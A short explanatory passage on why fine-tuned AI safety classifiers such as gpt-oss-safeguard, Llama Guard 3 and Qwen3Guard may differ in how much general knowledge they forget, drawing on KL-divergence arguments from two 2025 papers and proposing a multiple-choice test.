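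*Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes the advantage of reinforcement learning to its use of answers from the current version of the model. Supervised training also caused substantially less forgetting when it used new answers generated by the model at each pass. If OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard with reinforcement fine-tuning, as it did the internal Safety Reasoner, that may help explain why the model retained its general knowledge so well.

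According to *RL's Razor* (2025), forgetting under both kinds of training depends on how far the model's answers on the new task have moved from its parent's, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose a classifier gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.99 for some text. If its parent gave the word 0.90, the divergence is about 0.07, counting all other answers as one alternative. If its parent gave it only 0.01, because a pretrained model tends to continue the text rather than judge it, the divergence is about 4.5.

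By this rule, Llama Guard 3, whose parent is a pretrained model, should lose more than Qwen3Guard, whose parent already follows instructions. But much of the change in a pretrained model may come from learning to answer with a verdict at all, and the abilities it appears to lose could be masked rather than erased. Asking both classifiers and both parents plain-text multiple-choice questions would test the prediction while requiring only one-letter answers.
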